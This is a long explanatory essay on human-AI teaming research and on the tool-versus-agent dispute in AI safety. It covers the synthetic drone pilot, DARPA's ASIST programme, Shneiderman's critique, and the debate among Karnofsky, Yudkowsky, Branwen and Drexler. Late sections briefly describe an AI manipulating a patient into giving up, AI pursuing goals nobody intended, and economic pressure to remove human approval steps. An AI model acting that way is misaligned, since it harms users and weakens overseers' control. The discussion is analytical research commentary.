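This measure would make little sense for one person using an autopilot, because that person has nobody to negotiate with. To apply it to a computer program, the laboratory had to give the program a crew member's job. The idea of a team did influence the experiments, but it came from the laboratory's earlier work on people. The project already had its name in a 2010 paper, two years before the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to think about collaboration.

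### Building the synthetic pilot

A group at the Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, vision and other mental processes. The program had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could read misspelled messages. The laboratory and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had funded earlier stages of the project. One aim was to reduce the number of people needed for experiments and training exercises. Cooke and colleagues also told the Navy that the work mattered because the military was moving "from human supervisory control of automation to human-automation teaming".

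People had to adapt to the program before researchers could compare it with a human. The laboratory's crews had always talked through headsets, but Cooke and colleagues switched them to typed messages, partly because the program handled text better than speech and partly because military command centres were increasingly using text. In a preliminary comparison of 20 human crews, typed messages went unread for an average of 10.5 seconds. The program still had trouble processing the range of things people naturally type, so the researchers gave its partners a template to follow.

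### What 30 crews did

In the main experiment, the pilot was synthetic in ten crews, a human novice in ten, and an experimenter in the other ten. The experimenter followed a script, asking for information and passing it on at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in one seven-hour session.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
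| Crew's mission score (starts at 1,000, minus penalties) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (same method) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Updates on the crew's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the experiment, concluded that crews with the synthetic pilot did as well on their missions as crews of human novices but dealt with each target less efficiently. The finding of equal mission performance is weaker than it sounds because, although the difference in scores was not statistically significant, ten crews of each kind are too few to rule out a real difference in either direction. In four missions the program also stopped responding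 to its crew, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

Cooke and colleagues distinguish "pushing" information, or offering it before anyone asks, from "pulling" it, or asking for it. Good crews push more and pull less as they gain experience. The best-known finding is that crews with the synthetic pilot gave fewer updates and repeated more requests. The researchers concluded that these crews relied too much on pulling.

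Crews with the synthetic pilot averaged 5.5 questions about each other's status in the first mission, while the human novices averaged 14.2. By the fifth mission, the novices had dropped to 7.4 and the synthetic crews were at 5.8. The synthetic crews asked fewer questions in both missions, but they showed no sign of learning to work together, and their mission scores fell over the session.

Only the crews with the expert improved their mission scores. By asking for the right information at the right time, the expert seems to have taught the other two members when to offer it, without ever giving a lesson. Cooke and colleagues suggested that an expert synthetic teammate could train crews in the same way, which is plausible, though the expert in their experiment was a person.

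### The missing autopilot

Every crew in the experiment had either a person or the program as its pilot. A researcher who thought of the program as a tool would probably have added crews in which the photographer typed the height into an ordinary autopilot. Those crews might have outscored the ones with the synthetic pilot, since they would have had less to negotiate. In the preliminary study of typed messages, crews with shorter delays got higher scores.

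The choice to compare the synthetic teammate with a human is one of the project's clearest cases of a description affecting a method. That choice was reasonable for a program meant to stand in for a person in training exercises, but the comparison cannot show whether a drone crew is better off with a machine that talks or with a better control panel.

### People who pretend to be machines

The synthetic pilot took years to build and still broke down, so researchers often use a person instead. In these "Wizard of Oz" studies, participants believe they are working with an AI system while a member of the research team secretly plays its part. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, used this method with a simulated drone and found that trust was related to the crew's performance. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by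 Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), also used it, to study how trust relates to offering information before anyone asks for it.

Besides being convenient, this method allows concerns about teaming "to drive development of autonomy", Cooke said in a keynote talk. Researchers can find out how a good machine teammate should behave before engineers build one. Cooke was openly proposing that the description should come before the technology.

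The drawback is that the "machine" has a human's common sense. Such a study can show how people respond to a partner they believe is artificial, but not how much trust a real system deserves. It also leaves out faults that only real software has, such as the synthetic pilot's tendency to fall silent.

### ASIST and the socially intelligent adviser

DARPA funded a much larger attempt to build the missing skills, a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). The programme aimed to build machines that could infer people's goals and knowledge, predict what they would need, and act as "adaptable and resilient AI teammates", according to DARPA's *ASIST*. Psychologists call the human ability to work out what someone else believes or intends "theory of mind".

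The company Aptima, which later promoted the word "sidekick", ran the evaluation with Cooke's group at Arizona State University. When Aptima announced its contract, it said current AI was "a good tool" but "a poor teammate", because it could find the fastest route to disaster victims but not understand why a rescue team might leave that route.

Huang (2023) directly links ASIST to the synthetic pilot, citing the pilot's failure to anticipate what its crew needed to know. The paper begins with the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people after automated software wrongly predicted a stall and pushed the aircraft's nose down. It suggests that a more advanced system could have inferred what the pilots believed and told them how to solve the problem. An engineer who thought of the software as a tool would more likely have started by asking why it wrongly predicted a stall and how pilots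 could switch it off.

ASIST began testing people in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions. Its researchers used the video game Minecraft because it was easy to modify and people could take part from home. Huang reports the first study in *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents*. In it, 57 people each searched a damaged building alone for victims to rescue. Rescuing a low-risk victim took 7.5 seconds and earned 10 points, or about 1.3 points a second. Rescuing a high-risk victim took 15 seconds and earned 30 points, or 2 points a second, but high-risk victims died after five minutes.

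Only some players learned about this trade-off in training. AI agents watched the players and tried to infer what each one knew and which type of victim the player would rescue next. For example, a player who runs past several low-risk victims to reach a high-risk one probably knows the point values. Three human observers did the same from video, as a benchmark for the agents.

### Did the advice help?

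The third ASIST study tested advisers on real teams. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind in artificial social intelligence* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes 113 teams, each made up of a medic, an engineer and a transporter. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers from different research groups. Each team carried out two 17-minute missions.

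The programme's rules required the AI advisers to help with teamwork, not with the rescue itself. The advisers could see what team members saw and did, but they could not move through the building, treat victims or know in advance where the victims were. These limits made sense for testing social skill, but they also ruled out the help that Aptima had called AI's strength, such as finding the fastest route. The study therefore could not show whether a team would gain more from a socially aware adviser or a good map.

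Bendell and colleagues rated each person's potential for the task from sense of direction, gaming experience and a skills test. They rated potential for teamwork from three psychological tests, including one of reading emotions in photographs of eyes. They then compared teams low on both ratings with teams high on both, which together made up about half of the original 113 teams.

Among these teams, the type of adviser made no significant difference to mission scores overall. AI advice helped the weaker teams about as much as human advice did, and may have made the stronger teams worse. Teams without an adviser lost more time when falling rubble trapped people. These results are encouraging but tentative, because only 29 teams had a human adviser or no adviser, and some of the groups compared probably contained just a few teams after Bendell and colleagues set aside the mixed teams.

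*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* found that teams performed better when an adviser gave objective information to the right person at the right time. Messages meant only to motivate people made teams perform worse. A well-designed alert system might also have sent the useful messages, but choosing the right recipient and moment required the adviser to keep track of what each person knew.

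People's opinions of the advisers were a poor guide to how well their teams were doing, so a researcher who relied on questionnaires could easily mistake a likeable adviser for a helpful one. In the third study, the teams that found the AI most reasonable tended to be strong on teamwork and weak on the task, and these teams had the lowest mission scores. The fourth study used a bomb-disposal task, and the AI could send messages and offer people a choice of replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that a team's performance did not significantly affect its opinion of the adviser.

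ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reviewed the programme after it ended. Adam Fouse of Aptima said that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had proved "a bit limited", and that AI as a real-time team member was still in the future. The article repeated Aptima's contract announcement almost word for word in calling AI a good tool and a poor teammate.

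ASIST's most lasting product may be its data. The fourth study alone recorded 1,160 games, which ASU News called the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. Researchers are still using the programme's data. *TRIBE* (2026) predicts how well the search-and-rescue teams perform from transcripts of their speech, without using the game's record of their actions.

### Which machines count as teammates

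Hughes and Habli trace the term "human-AI team" back to a 2022 review of 76 empirical articles on human-autonomy teaming. The review included only studies in which the machine's work and results depended on other team members. The machine also had to reach at least level five on the ten-level scale of autonomy, and people had to recognise it as a distinct team member with its own role.

RoboLeader, the convoy adviser at step five, would barely qualify. A planner that listed several good routes and let the officer choose would not qualify, even if it led to better decisions. The review decided what counted as a team by using levels of autonomy, which the Defense Science Board had told the Pentagon to abandon. It could compare teammates with each other but not with most of the tools they might replace, because its rules excluded those tools.

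The review also contains evidence that the change in terminology followed advances in the technology. The reviewers found the idea of machines as team members in work from the 1990s, but thought the term "human-autonomy team" spread in the late 2010s because advances in AI had made such machines practical to study.

Hughes and Habli used a looser test to find out what researchers were calling a team. They searched three databases for the phrase "human-AI team" in papers published before April 2025 and got 552 results. Removing duplicates, books and other unsuitable items left 366. They then kept only papers that used the phrase in the title or keywords and were about such teams, which left 252. Further cuts, mostly of papers with no detail about the team or no experiment, left 53 papers containing 54 studies.

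They coded each study by how much the members depended on each other, whether the members could swap jobs, who led, and how messages passed between them. Five combinations of these features came up at least three times.

| Hughes and Habli's name | How the team works | Example | Studies (share of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One AI advises one person, who decides | Labelling photographs | 18 (33%) |
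| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members do different jobs and share leadership | A drone crew | 11 (20%) |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person leads one AI, and neither can finish alone | The cooking game *Overcooked* | 6 (11%) |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job as equals | The car-football game *Rocket League* | 4 (7%) |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job as equals | A group quiz | 3 (6%) |

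The other 12 studies did not fit any of these groups. Like Cooke's, the drone crew in the table has a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, but its AI is the navigator.

Hughes and Habli warn that results from one kind of team are unlikely to apply to another. A study of *Rocket League* might show how a person and an AI should share leadership, but it wouldn't help someone who checks an AI's labels on photographs, because that person is always in charge. They also apply a stricter definition, under which the AI must have abilities that people lack and be more than a simple tool. This definition would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, including every study of an AI assistant.

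Their warning also applies to the synthetic pilot results. The finding that a pilot should volunteer information comes from a crew whose members constantly need things from each other. It may not hold for an assistant that one person consults occasionally, because unrequested messages could simply distract that person.

### What team experiments find and what they miss

The best argument for the team approach comes from the synthetic pilot's results. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the program averaged 889 on the pilot's score, well above the human novices' 765. With two people in its crew, it averaged 608. Researchers who had tested it only with software would have concluded that it flew better than a beginner. Some of the drop probably came from crashes and misunderstood messages rather than deeper failures of teamwork, but a real crew would suffer from those too.

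The synthetic crews scored about as well on their missions as the human novices, so much of the problem would also not have shown in the scores alone. The researchers had to look at individual targets and messages to see that the crews were slow and were not learning to anticipate each other. A tool designer could have discovered this by testing the program with a whole crew, but someone who pictures a single user is less likely to recruit three people and record what they say to each other.

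The same approach favours problems that show up in conversation within a few hours. Cooke's participants had never met. Most of the studies Hughes and Habli coded paired one person with one AI, often in a game. These experiments suit questions about communication, early trust and how quickly people come to understand each other. They are much less useful for studying a soldier who has used the same system for a year and stopped checking it.

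They also tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. The usual definitions of a team include a shared goal, so researchers generally give the machine the team's goal before the experiment starts. ASIST's agents had to infer what people wanted, but people did not have to do the same for the agents. Hughes and Habli found no study in which the humans and the AI held opposing views by design, and so none in which they had to negotiate over a conflict. Their search would have missed papers that used only older terms such as "human-autonomy teaming", so such experiments may exist.

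This gap is weak evidence that the word "teammate" narrowed the research on the synthetic pilot, because people had written the pilot's rules for one task and it had little opportunity to develop an aim of its own. The evidence is also weak for the ASIST advisers, which could do harm only by sending bad advice. The gap is stronger evidence in recent experiments with language models, which can misread a goal or follow it in ways nobody intended.

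Researchers could study the problem without waiting for a dangerous machine. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, they could tell the person playing the AI to pursue a slightly different goal from the crew's, such as saving fuel at the expense of photographs, and see how long the crew took to notice. The existing measures of trust and communication would then show whether crews that work smoothly with the machine are better or worse at spotting the different goal.

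## The proposal to stop calling machines teammates

Ben Shneiderman wants researchers to stop treating machines as teammates, an idea that those who run experiments on human-AI teams have mostly taken for granted. Shneiderman (2020) wrote in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," and he expects designers who stop thinking of them that way to build better machines. According to HFES's *Book Review*, his later book on the subject pairs rival images of AI. For example, he prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents and "tele-bots" to teammates. A supertool is a heavily automated device that a person still controls.

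The proposal depends on the assumption that what people call a machine can influence how engineers design it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* makes the broader claim that the way people talk about AI affects both how they design it and what policies they write. Shneiderman is more specific about how this might happen.

### From a word to a worse machine

Someone who sets out to build a teammate will probably picture a human one, and may put a lot of work into making the machine talk or react like a person. Shneiderman thinks this wastes computers' distinctive features, such as fast algorithms, sensors, information-rich displays, and motors that can be stronger or steadier than a hand. A surgical robot is useful because it lets a surgeon cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach, and behaving like a second surgeon would not make it cut any better.

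IBM's guidance on AI design encouraged designers to build systems that win the user's affection and create "a full emotional bond". Shneiderman questioned this advice, which makes sense for a companion but not for a device.

His other main argument is about responsibility. If a person clearly answers for mistakes, designers have a reason to add records of what the machine did and clear feedback about its state. They can use those records to see where to retrain users or change the design. If people see the machine as a partner that shares the blame, designers are under less pressure to do this. This is the best part of Shneiderman's case, because it explains how a word could lead to accidents even if nobody mistakes the machine for a person.

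Some of his opponents' writing supports the worry. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2024) defend teaming and insist that humans keep ultimate authority. But they also recommend "shared responsibilities" between a self-driving car and its driver, without explaining who would answer for a crash.

The accidents that Shneiderman cites are weaker evidence. He blames too much autonomy for the Boeing 737 Max crashes, among others. Boeing's designers believed their software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. But Boeing had not presented the software to pilots at all, let alone as a teammate. Hiding it from the crew also broke several rules in *Ten Challenges*, the 2004 essay on making automation a "team player". Huang used the same crashes to argue for machines that understand pilots better. Both camps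 object to automation that acts without pilots' knowledge, so the crashes do not favour either.

Tesla's "Autopilot" is a better example of a harmful name. Shneiderman thinks it overstates what the car can do and may make drivers less watchful. But the name implies that the car can operate without a person, which is a different mistake from treating it as a teammate.

### A pain pump with high automation and high control

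The ten-step scale of autonomy implies that each increase in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman admits that he repeated this idea in his own textbook. He now treats the two as separate quantities and argues that a good design can have plenty of both. In one of his examples, he imagines four versions of a pump that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

| | Low automation | High automation |
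|---|---|---|
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and the pump then blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose for that patient and disease, prevents overdoses and explains the limits |

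The automated pump without a trigger is flawed because its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Adding the trigger fixes this without removing any automation. Shneiderman also proposes that a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, review their records and use the data to improve the next model.

The example shows that more automation need not reduce control, but it is less clear that the advanced pump gives the patient as much control as the simple trigger. A squeeze on the simple pump delivers a known dose, while a squeeze on the advanced one is closer to a request, since the software decides how much to give. The patient may have better control over the pain but less over the dose. Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Without them, a designer could describe almost any popular product as high in both.

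He accepts less human control over devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before anyone could intervene. People who play the piano for pleasure may not want a machine's help at all.

Shneiderman is also closer to the teaming researchers than his slogan suggests. He approvingly quotes the "Seven Deadly Myths" essay and the Defense Science Board's criticism of levels of autonomy. Matthew Johnson, who helped write the essay, also developed the coactive design that Shneiderman rejects. Shneiderman's rules for designers include showing the machine's state continuously and making actions quick and reversible. These are much the same as the observability and directability that Christoffersen and Woods wanted from automated team players.

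The approaches do differ on how a machine should learn what people intend. *Ten Challenges* calls for machines that work out what their partners intend and whether they are struggling, and that negotiate over goals. Shneiderman wants users to state their intentions through the controls. McCarthy reports that the user of a supertool is supposed to preview an action, then select and start it, then manage it as it runs.

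### Can a machine be a teammate at all?

Other critics have argued that machines are not teammates, whatever effects the word has. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass held that robots could not be teammates, mainly because they lacked robust mental models and had limited self-awareness. According to McCarthy, they required a team member to share mental models and a goal with the others, put the group's needs before its own, see interdependence as good, know and fulfil its role, and trust the others and be trusted by them.

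Defenders of the term usually reply that people work in teams with dogs to find explosives or survivors, even though dogs do not have human minds either. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) put the question to an online group of human factors researchers. Nancy Cooke suggested thinking of machine teammates as "members of another species", but added that this did not make the machines human-like or put them in control.

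Dogs show that a team member does not need a human mind, which counts against Groom and Nass. But the comparison also supports much of Shneiderman's point about responsibility, because when a search dog misses a survivor, the handler or the organisation is held responsible, not the dog.

McCarthy also thinks the machines' shortcomings may be temporary. That is a good answer when the requirement is an ability, such as keeping track of what a partner knows, which language models already do far better than the robots of 2007. It is a weaker answer when the requirement is to put the group's needs first, because a machine with no needs of its own has nothing to give up, and one with its own aims might be harder to trust.

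A loose definition, on the other hand, would include simple tools. Christopher Miller, who had worked on the Army's helicopter associate, pointed out in the same discussion that even a lever could be said to share a goal with its user and have a different role. He agreed with Cooke that machines can be teammates, but thought calling them that became useful only as they grew more complex and independent. He observed that people who hit their thumb with a hammer blame themselves, but said he would be more likely to blame a computer or robot that did something harmful.

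Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson raise a different objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaboration implies parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it reaches a goal, but people choose the goal. Those people are often not the ones who work with the machine, since an employer usually owns the AI "co-worker".

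Xu and Gao, drawing on the National Academies report, answer that human teams are unequal too. Their members differ in ability, responsibility and authority, and a surgeon and a nurse can belong to the same team. This addresses the argument about status but not the one about ownership. Suppose a company installs a scheduling "teammate" that also reports each employee's work speed to managers. The system serves someone else's purpose, not the employees', and giving it a lower rank would not change that. Calling it a tool would help only if people also asked whose purpose it served.

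Teaming researchers have a more practical complaint about the tool camp's examples, which McCarthy says include digital cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots. Shneiderman also uses lifts, where a passenger presses a button and waits. In Cooke's drone crews, by contrast, the pilot and photographer had to negotiate over every target, and better controls would not have removed that need. Shneiderman partly concedes this, because he places complex, poorly understood tasks at the "research frontier", where he most wants high automation and high control together. The lift is also an odd example of augmentation, since its automation replaced a human operator.

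### A dispute between neighbouring fields

Shneiderman works in human-computer interaction, while most teaming researchers work in human factors, a field that has long depended on military funding. In March 2021 he began sending notes on "human-centered AI" to a few dozen colleagues. In *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, Stephanidis and Shneiderman (2023) credit the notes with starting a new scientific community.

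Shneiderman's objections were partly about what the machines were for. In *Human-Centered AI*, a set of slides on the National Academies' website, he used the heading "Human-AI Teaming for Peacemakers/Peacekeepers" and listed negotiation and diplomacy, so he was evidently willing to use the word "teaming" for a purpose he liked. He contrasted this with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had written of winning the "AI era" and, by his count, used "win" 35 times.

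The campaign put some pressure on teaming researchers. In the 2023 discussion, Güliz Tokadlı said peer reviewers were always raising the distinction between tools and teammates. Researchers therefore had to defend the word "teammate", though this doesn't show that they changed their experiments. Endsley repeated the National Academies committee's defence of the word and its admission that AI did not yet live up to it. Although Wei Xu had worked with Shneiderman to promote human-centered AI, he wrote a defence of teaming for a computing magazine because he thought its readers needed a human factors perspective.

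Companies also have an interest in the vocabulary. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kartik Talamadupula, whose employer sells an operating system for "hybrid workforces", makes the case for teaming. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replies that calling AI a partner is a mistake because it anthropomorphizes the system. Etzioni co-founded an AI company, so neither is a disinterested observer. He does accept that people and AI can have a "symbiotic relationship", Licklider's image for a partnership.

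Researchers still use the word "teammate" for AI. In June 2025 the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making published *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) online, a set of essays that it printed in its June 2026 issue. The title treats the two descriptions as matters of degree and is a question about what engineers should build, which is more useful than asking what AI really is. But four months after the essays appeared online, the abstract of a human factors panel, *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), began by presenting it as an established fact that AI "evolves from tool to teammate".

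### Butlers, sidekicks and joint activity

Some researchers would rather drop both "teammate" and "tool". Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, told the 2023 group that "tool" is also dangerous because it hides how a machine's output changes a person's thinking. A machine that draws conclusions from data can influence what its user notices and how the user interprets it. Rayo prefers to design the "joint activity" of people and machines and judge the result by how well they do together.

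Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University thought neither label helped much, because a single word cannot give users an accurate idea of what an AI system can do. If he introduced an uncle who had suffered a stroke and sometimes could not find the right word, he said, people would adjust their expectations and be patient. Users likewise need to know a system's abilities, and a software update may make their old idea of them wrong.

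Bruni and colleagues, who called the debate sterile, started with a butler as their model. Their assistant for Army intelligence analysts was supposed to learn its users' preferences, anticipate their needs and remain discreet while it searched hundreds of thousands of documents in the background. When the team moved on to aircraft maintenance and missile defense, it found these principles too general. It reviewed more than a dozen projects and voted on six new principles, so the final theory of the sidekick came after much of the design work.

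The butler metaphor does lead to a different design from the team player metaphor. A discreet butler stays out of the way, whereas *Ten Challenges* rejects the idea that good automation should be barely noticeable. An unobtrusive machine suits an analyst reading reports, but an autopilot that corrects for ice on one wing without alerting the crew could get them killed. The job is a better guide than either metaphor to how noticeable the machine should be.

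### Which claims anyone could test

This dispute is partly about definitions and partly about predictions. Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University added a prediction in the 2023 discussion, warning that human-like machines might lead people to treat their human colleagues unfairly or rudely.

| Claim | What it is about | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A machine cannot be a teammate | The meaning of a word | None, because the answer depends on the definition |
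| The word "teammate" makes designers imitate people | Designers' behaviour | Give several design groups the same brief, changing only that word, and compare what they build |
| Supertools work better than machine partners | Performance | Build both for the same job and measure results and accidents |
| Talk of teammates blurs responsibility | Users and investigators | Describe the same failure in different words and see whom they blame |
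| Human-like machines harm relations between people | Behaviour at work | Compare how colleagues treat each other with and without such a machine |

In related work from a Navy laboratory, Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) found that users thought they were more accurate when their aid had the role of "tool" rather than "teammate". This finding is about users' confidence, which may not match their accuracy.

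None of the main contributors to the dispute reports having built both a supertool and a machine teammate for the same job and compared them. Shneiderman relies on examples of successful products and of accidents. Bruni and colleagues left comparison with other design frameworks for later. The Army's 1998 helicopter test came closer. It compared the same advanced cockpit with and without the associate, and crews reported less workload with it. But nobody had tried to make the cockpit without the associate the best possible tool.

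Studies of how well people and AI work together do not settle the matter either. Communications of the ACM cites MIT research in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. McCarthy describes a more encouraging study by Duros and colleagues, in which chemists predicted correctly about 66% of the time, a machine about 72%, and the two together about 76%. These results show that how people and machines divide the work matters, but they do not show which description leads to a better division.

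A failed aid for radiologists is some evidence against Shneiderman's theory about the word "teammate", because it suggests that designers can imitate a human expert without thinking of the machine as a teammate. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports that the system did not improve doctors' performance on average. Doctors often overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain, even where their own judgment was better. The essay calls the system a tool, and traces the deeper problem to its designers' decision to make it read scans as a radiologist would.

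## Tool AI or agent AI: the dispute within AI safety research

Shneiderman and his critics argued over whether a machine should be a tool or a teammate, while the dispute in AI safety was over whether it should be a tool or an agent. That dispute began with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

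The institute expected someone to build an unstoppable AI far more intelligent than people. This AI would try to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. The institute therefore wanted a theory of how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one that fits reasonably well with what people want. Karnofsky thought this was a huge bet on an untested theory. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such an AI above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the theory. He thought a tool would be much safer and that the institute had ignored this option.

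### A map that only shows the route

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The software isn't trying to make the driver take a particular route, so it has no reason to trick them.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the action, and so could leave out the instruction to act. IBM's Watson, for instance, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent but could just as easily have listed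 its best answers with a score for each.

Safety researchers had already discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, but they usually pictured an oracle as an agent with its own aims, locked in a box that kept it from pursuing them. Karnofsky's tool would have no aims. He expected that a very intelligent tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make all the earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

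He considered the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before a rival did. He replied that anyone so reckless would not apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against such people rather than more theory.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute had published almost nothing on whether advanced AI had to be an agent. Its supporters had referred him to two papers, but both assumed that it did. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the institute had never answered the tool argument clearly in writing, although he thought the argument was wrong. His admission is good evidence that describing AI as an agent had kept the institute from addressing whether it had to be one.

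### "Just more English"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "tool" sounds safe only because it is an English word. He said an engineer would have to turn it into mathematics, which could go wrong in much the same ways as an agent's.

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that tries every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew how to build four parts of this program: the ones that work out what the user wants, predict what actions will do, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result.

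Yudkowsky thought it would be especially hard for an AI to explain its recommendations. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require the program to give answers that people understand and believe. But a program that chooses answers by their effect on readers has begun to act on those readers. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, so the patient gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

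He also doubted that a planner much better than people could be as simple as a map. People took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they did it by inventing new mathematics and writing new programs. A planner that outdid them would also have to do original research and write code.

None of this shows that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. The main point in dispute was what people gain when a human has to approve a machine's suggestion. Neither man had a theory of this, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed to describe it precisely.

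Yudkowsky's reply also addresses whether the description steers research. He wrote that he would hire mostly the same people to build a tool as to build an agent, because both need a model of the world and a way to represent what the user wants. His one exception was that he would put less effort into the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves if the machine would never rewrite itself.

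### Why a tool might not stay a tool

Karnofsky expected AI to develop as tools because most software he knew of made suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest, such as software that moves data around a computer's memory or adjusts a car's fuel mix without anyone's approval.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen turned this observation into an economic argument. A person who has to approve each step limits how fast the whole process can go. If the person takes up a share *h* of the total time, then however fast the software becomes:

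maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ *h*

If software needs 30 minutes to prepare a plan and a person needs 30 minutes to check it, the person accounts for half the total time (*h* = 0.5), so even instant software would only double the speed. As the software improves, the check becomes the main cause of delay, and the employer has more reason to remove it.

The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", players work with chess programs. According to Branwen, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

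This is a better objection than the one Karnofsky had answered. He had imagined a reckless programmer who wanted power. In Branwen's argument, ordinary companies build agents because their customers want systems that act for them instead of only giving them information. Such companies might well use research on how to make agents safe, which gives researchers a reason to do it. The same demand for systems that act led the Air Force to want autonomous wingmen.

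Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. An agent can also choose to take no action and do only what a tool does, so in principle it never has to do worse.

But this argument uses the word "action" very broadly. Branwen counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine as a kind of agency. A network can make that choice without being able to send an email or move money. The examples show that good software makes many internal choices, but a person could still control what it does to the outside world.

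### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought both sides had focused too much on a single machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote that studies of very advanced AI usually treated it as the mind of a "rational utility-directed agent", a model first developed as an idealised picture of human decision makers. He preferred to start from how companies produce AI systems and what those systems do.

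In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argued that AI can gradually automate AI research and development. AI systems perform tasks, which he called providing services, and research and development is itself a collection of tasks. Automating it would result in a process that can develop a new service for almost any task. General intelligence would belong to the whole process, and no single system would need to have it. Agents would be "a class of service-providing products" (quoted on the EA Forum) rather than the force that drives progress.

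A drug company could use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan trials, with people deciding what to do between the stages. Each service would stop when its task was finished. Some services could act without human approval, as the software in a self-driving car does. Drexler's model therefore avoids part of Branwen's objection, because a company can remove the person from a narrow task without building a machine that has long-term plans.

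In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reader who had talked with Drexler several times called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. One difficulty is that customers may not want to connect the services themselves. Someone who asks for a profitable online shop would like one system to handle everything, and a developer can build that system by having a planner call the other services. Many of today's agents work roughly this way, with a language model calling a search engine, a code editor and a payment system. The same product can therefore fit both Drexler's description and the agent description.

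*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* offers a historical explanation for why AI is described as an agent. Much of the concern about AI dates from a time when people found it very hard to imagine general intelligence as anything other than a utility maximiser. Modern neural networks have no explicit utility function. On this view, early safety researchers based their description on the theory available to them, and the description stayed in use after the reasons for it no longer applied.

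### Did the tool idea move money?

Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and gives away the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He published his reasons both when he rejected the view of AI as an agent and later when he controlled grants, so he left a clearer record than any Pentagon official in the earlier cases.

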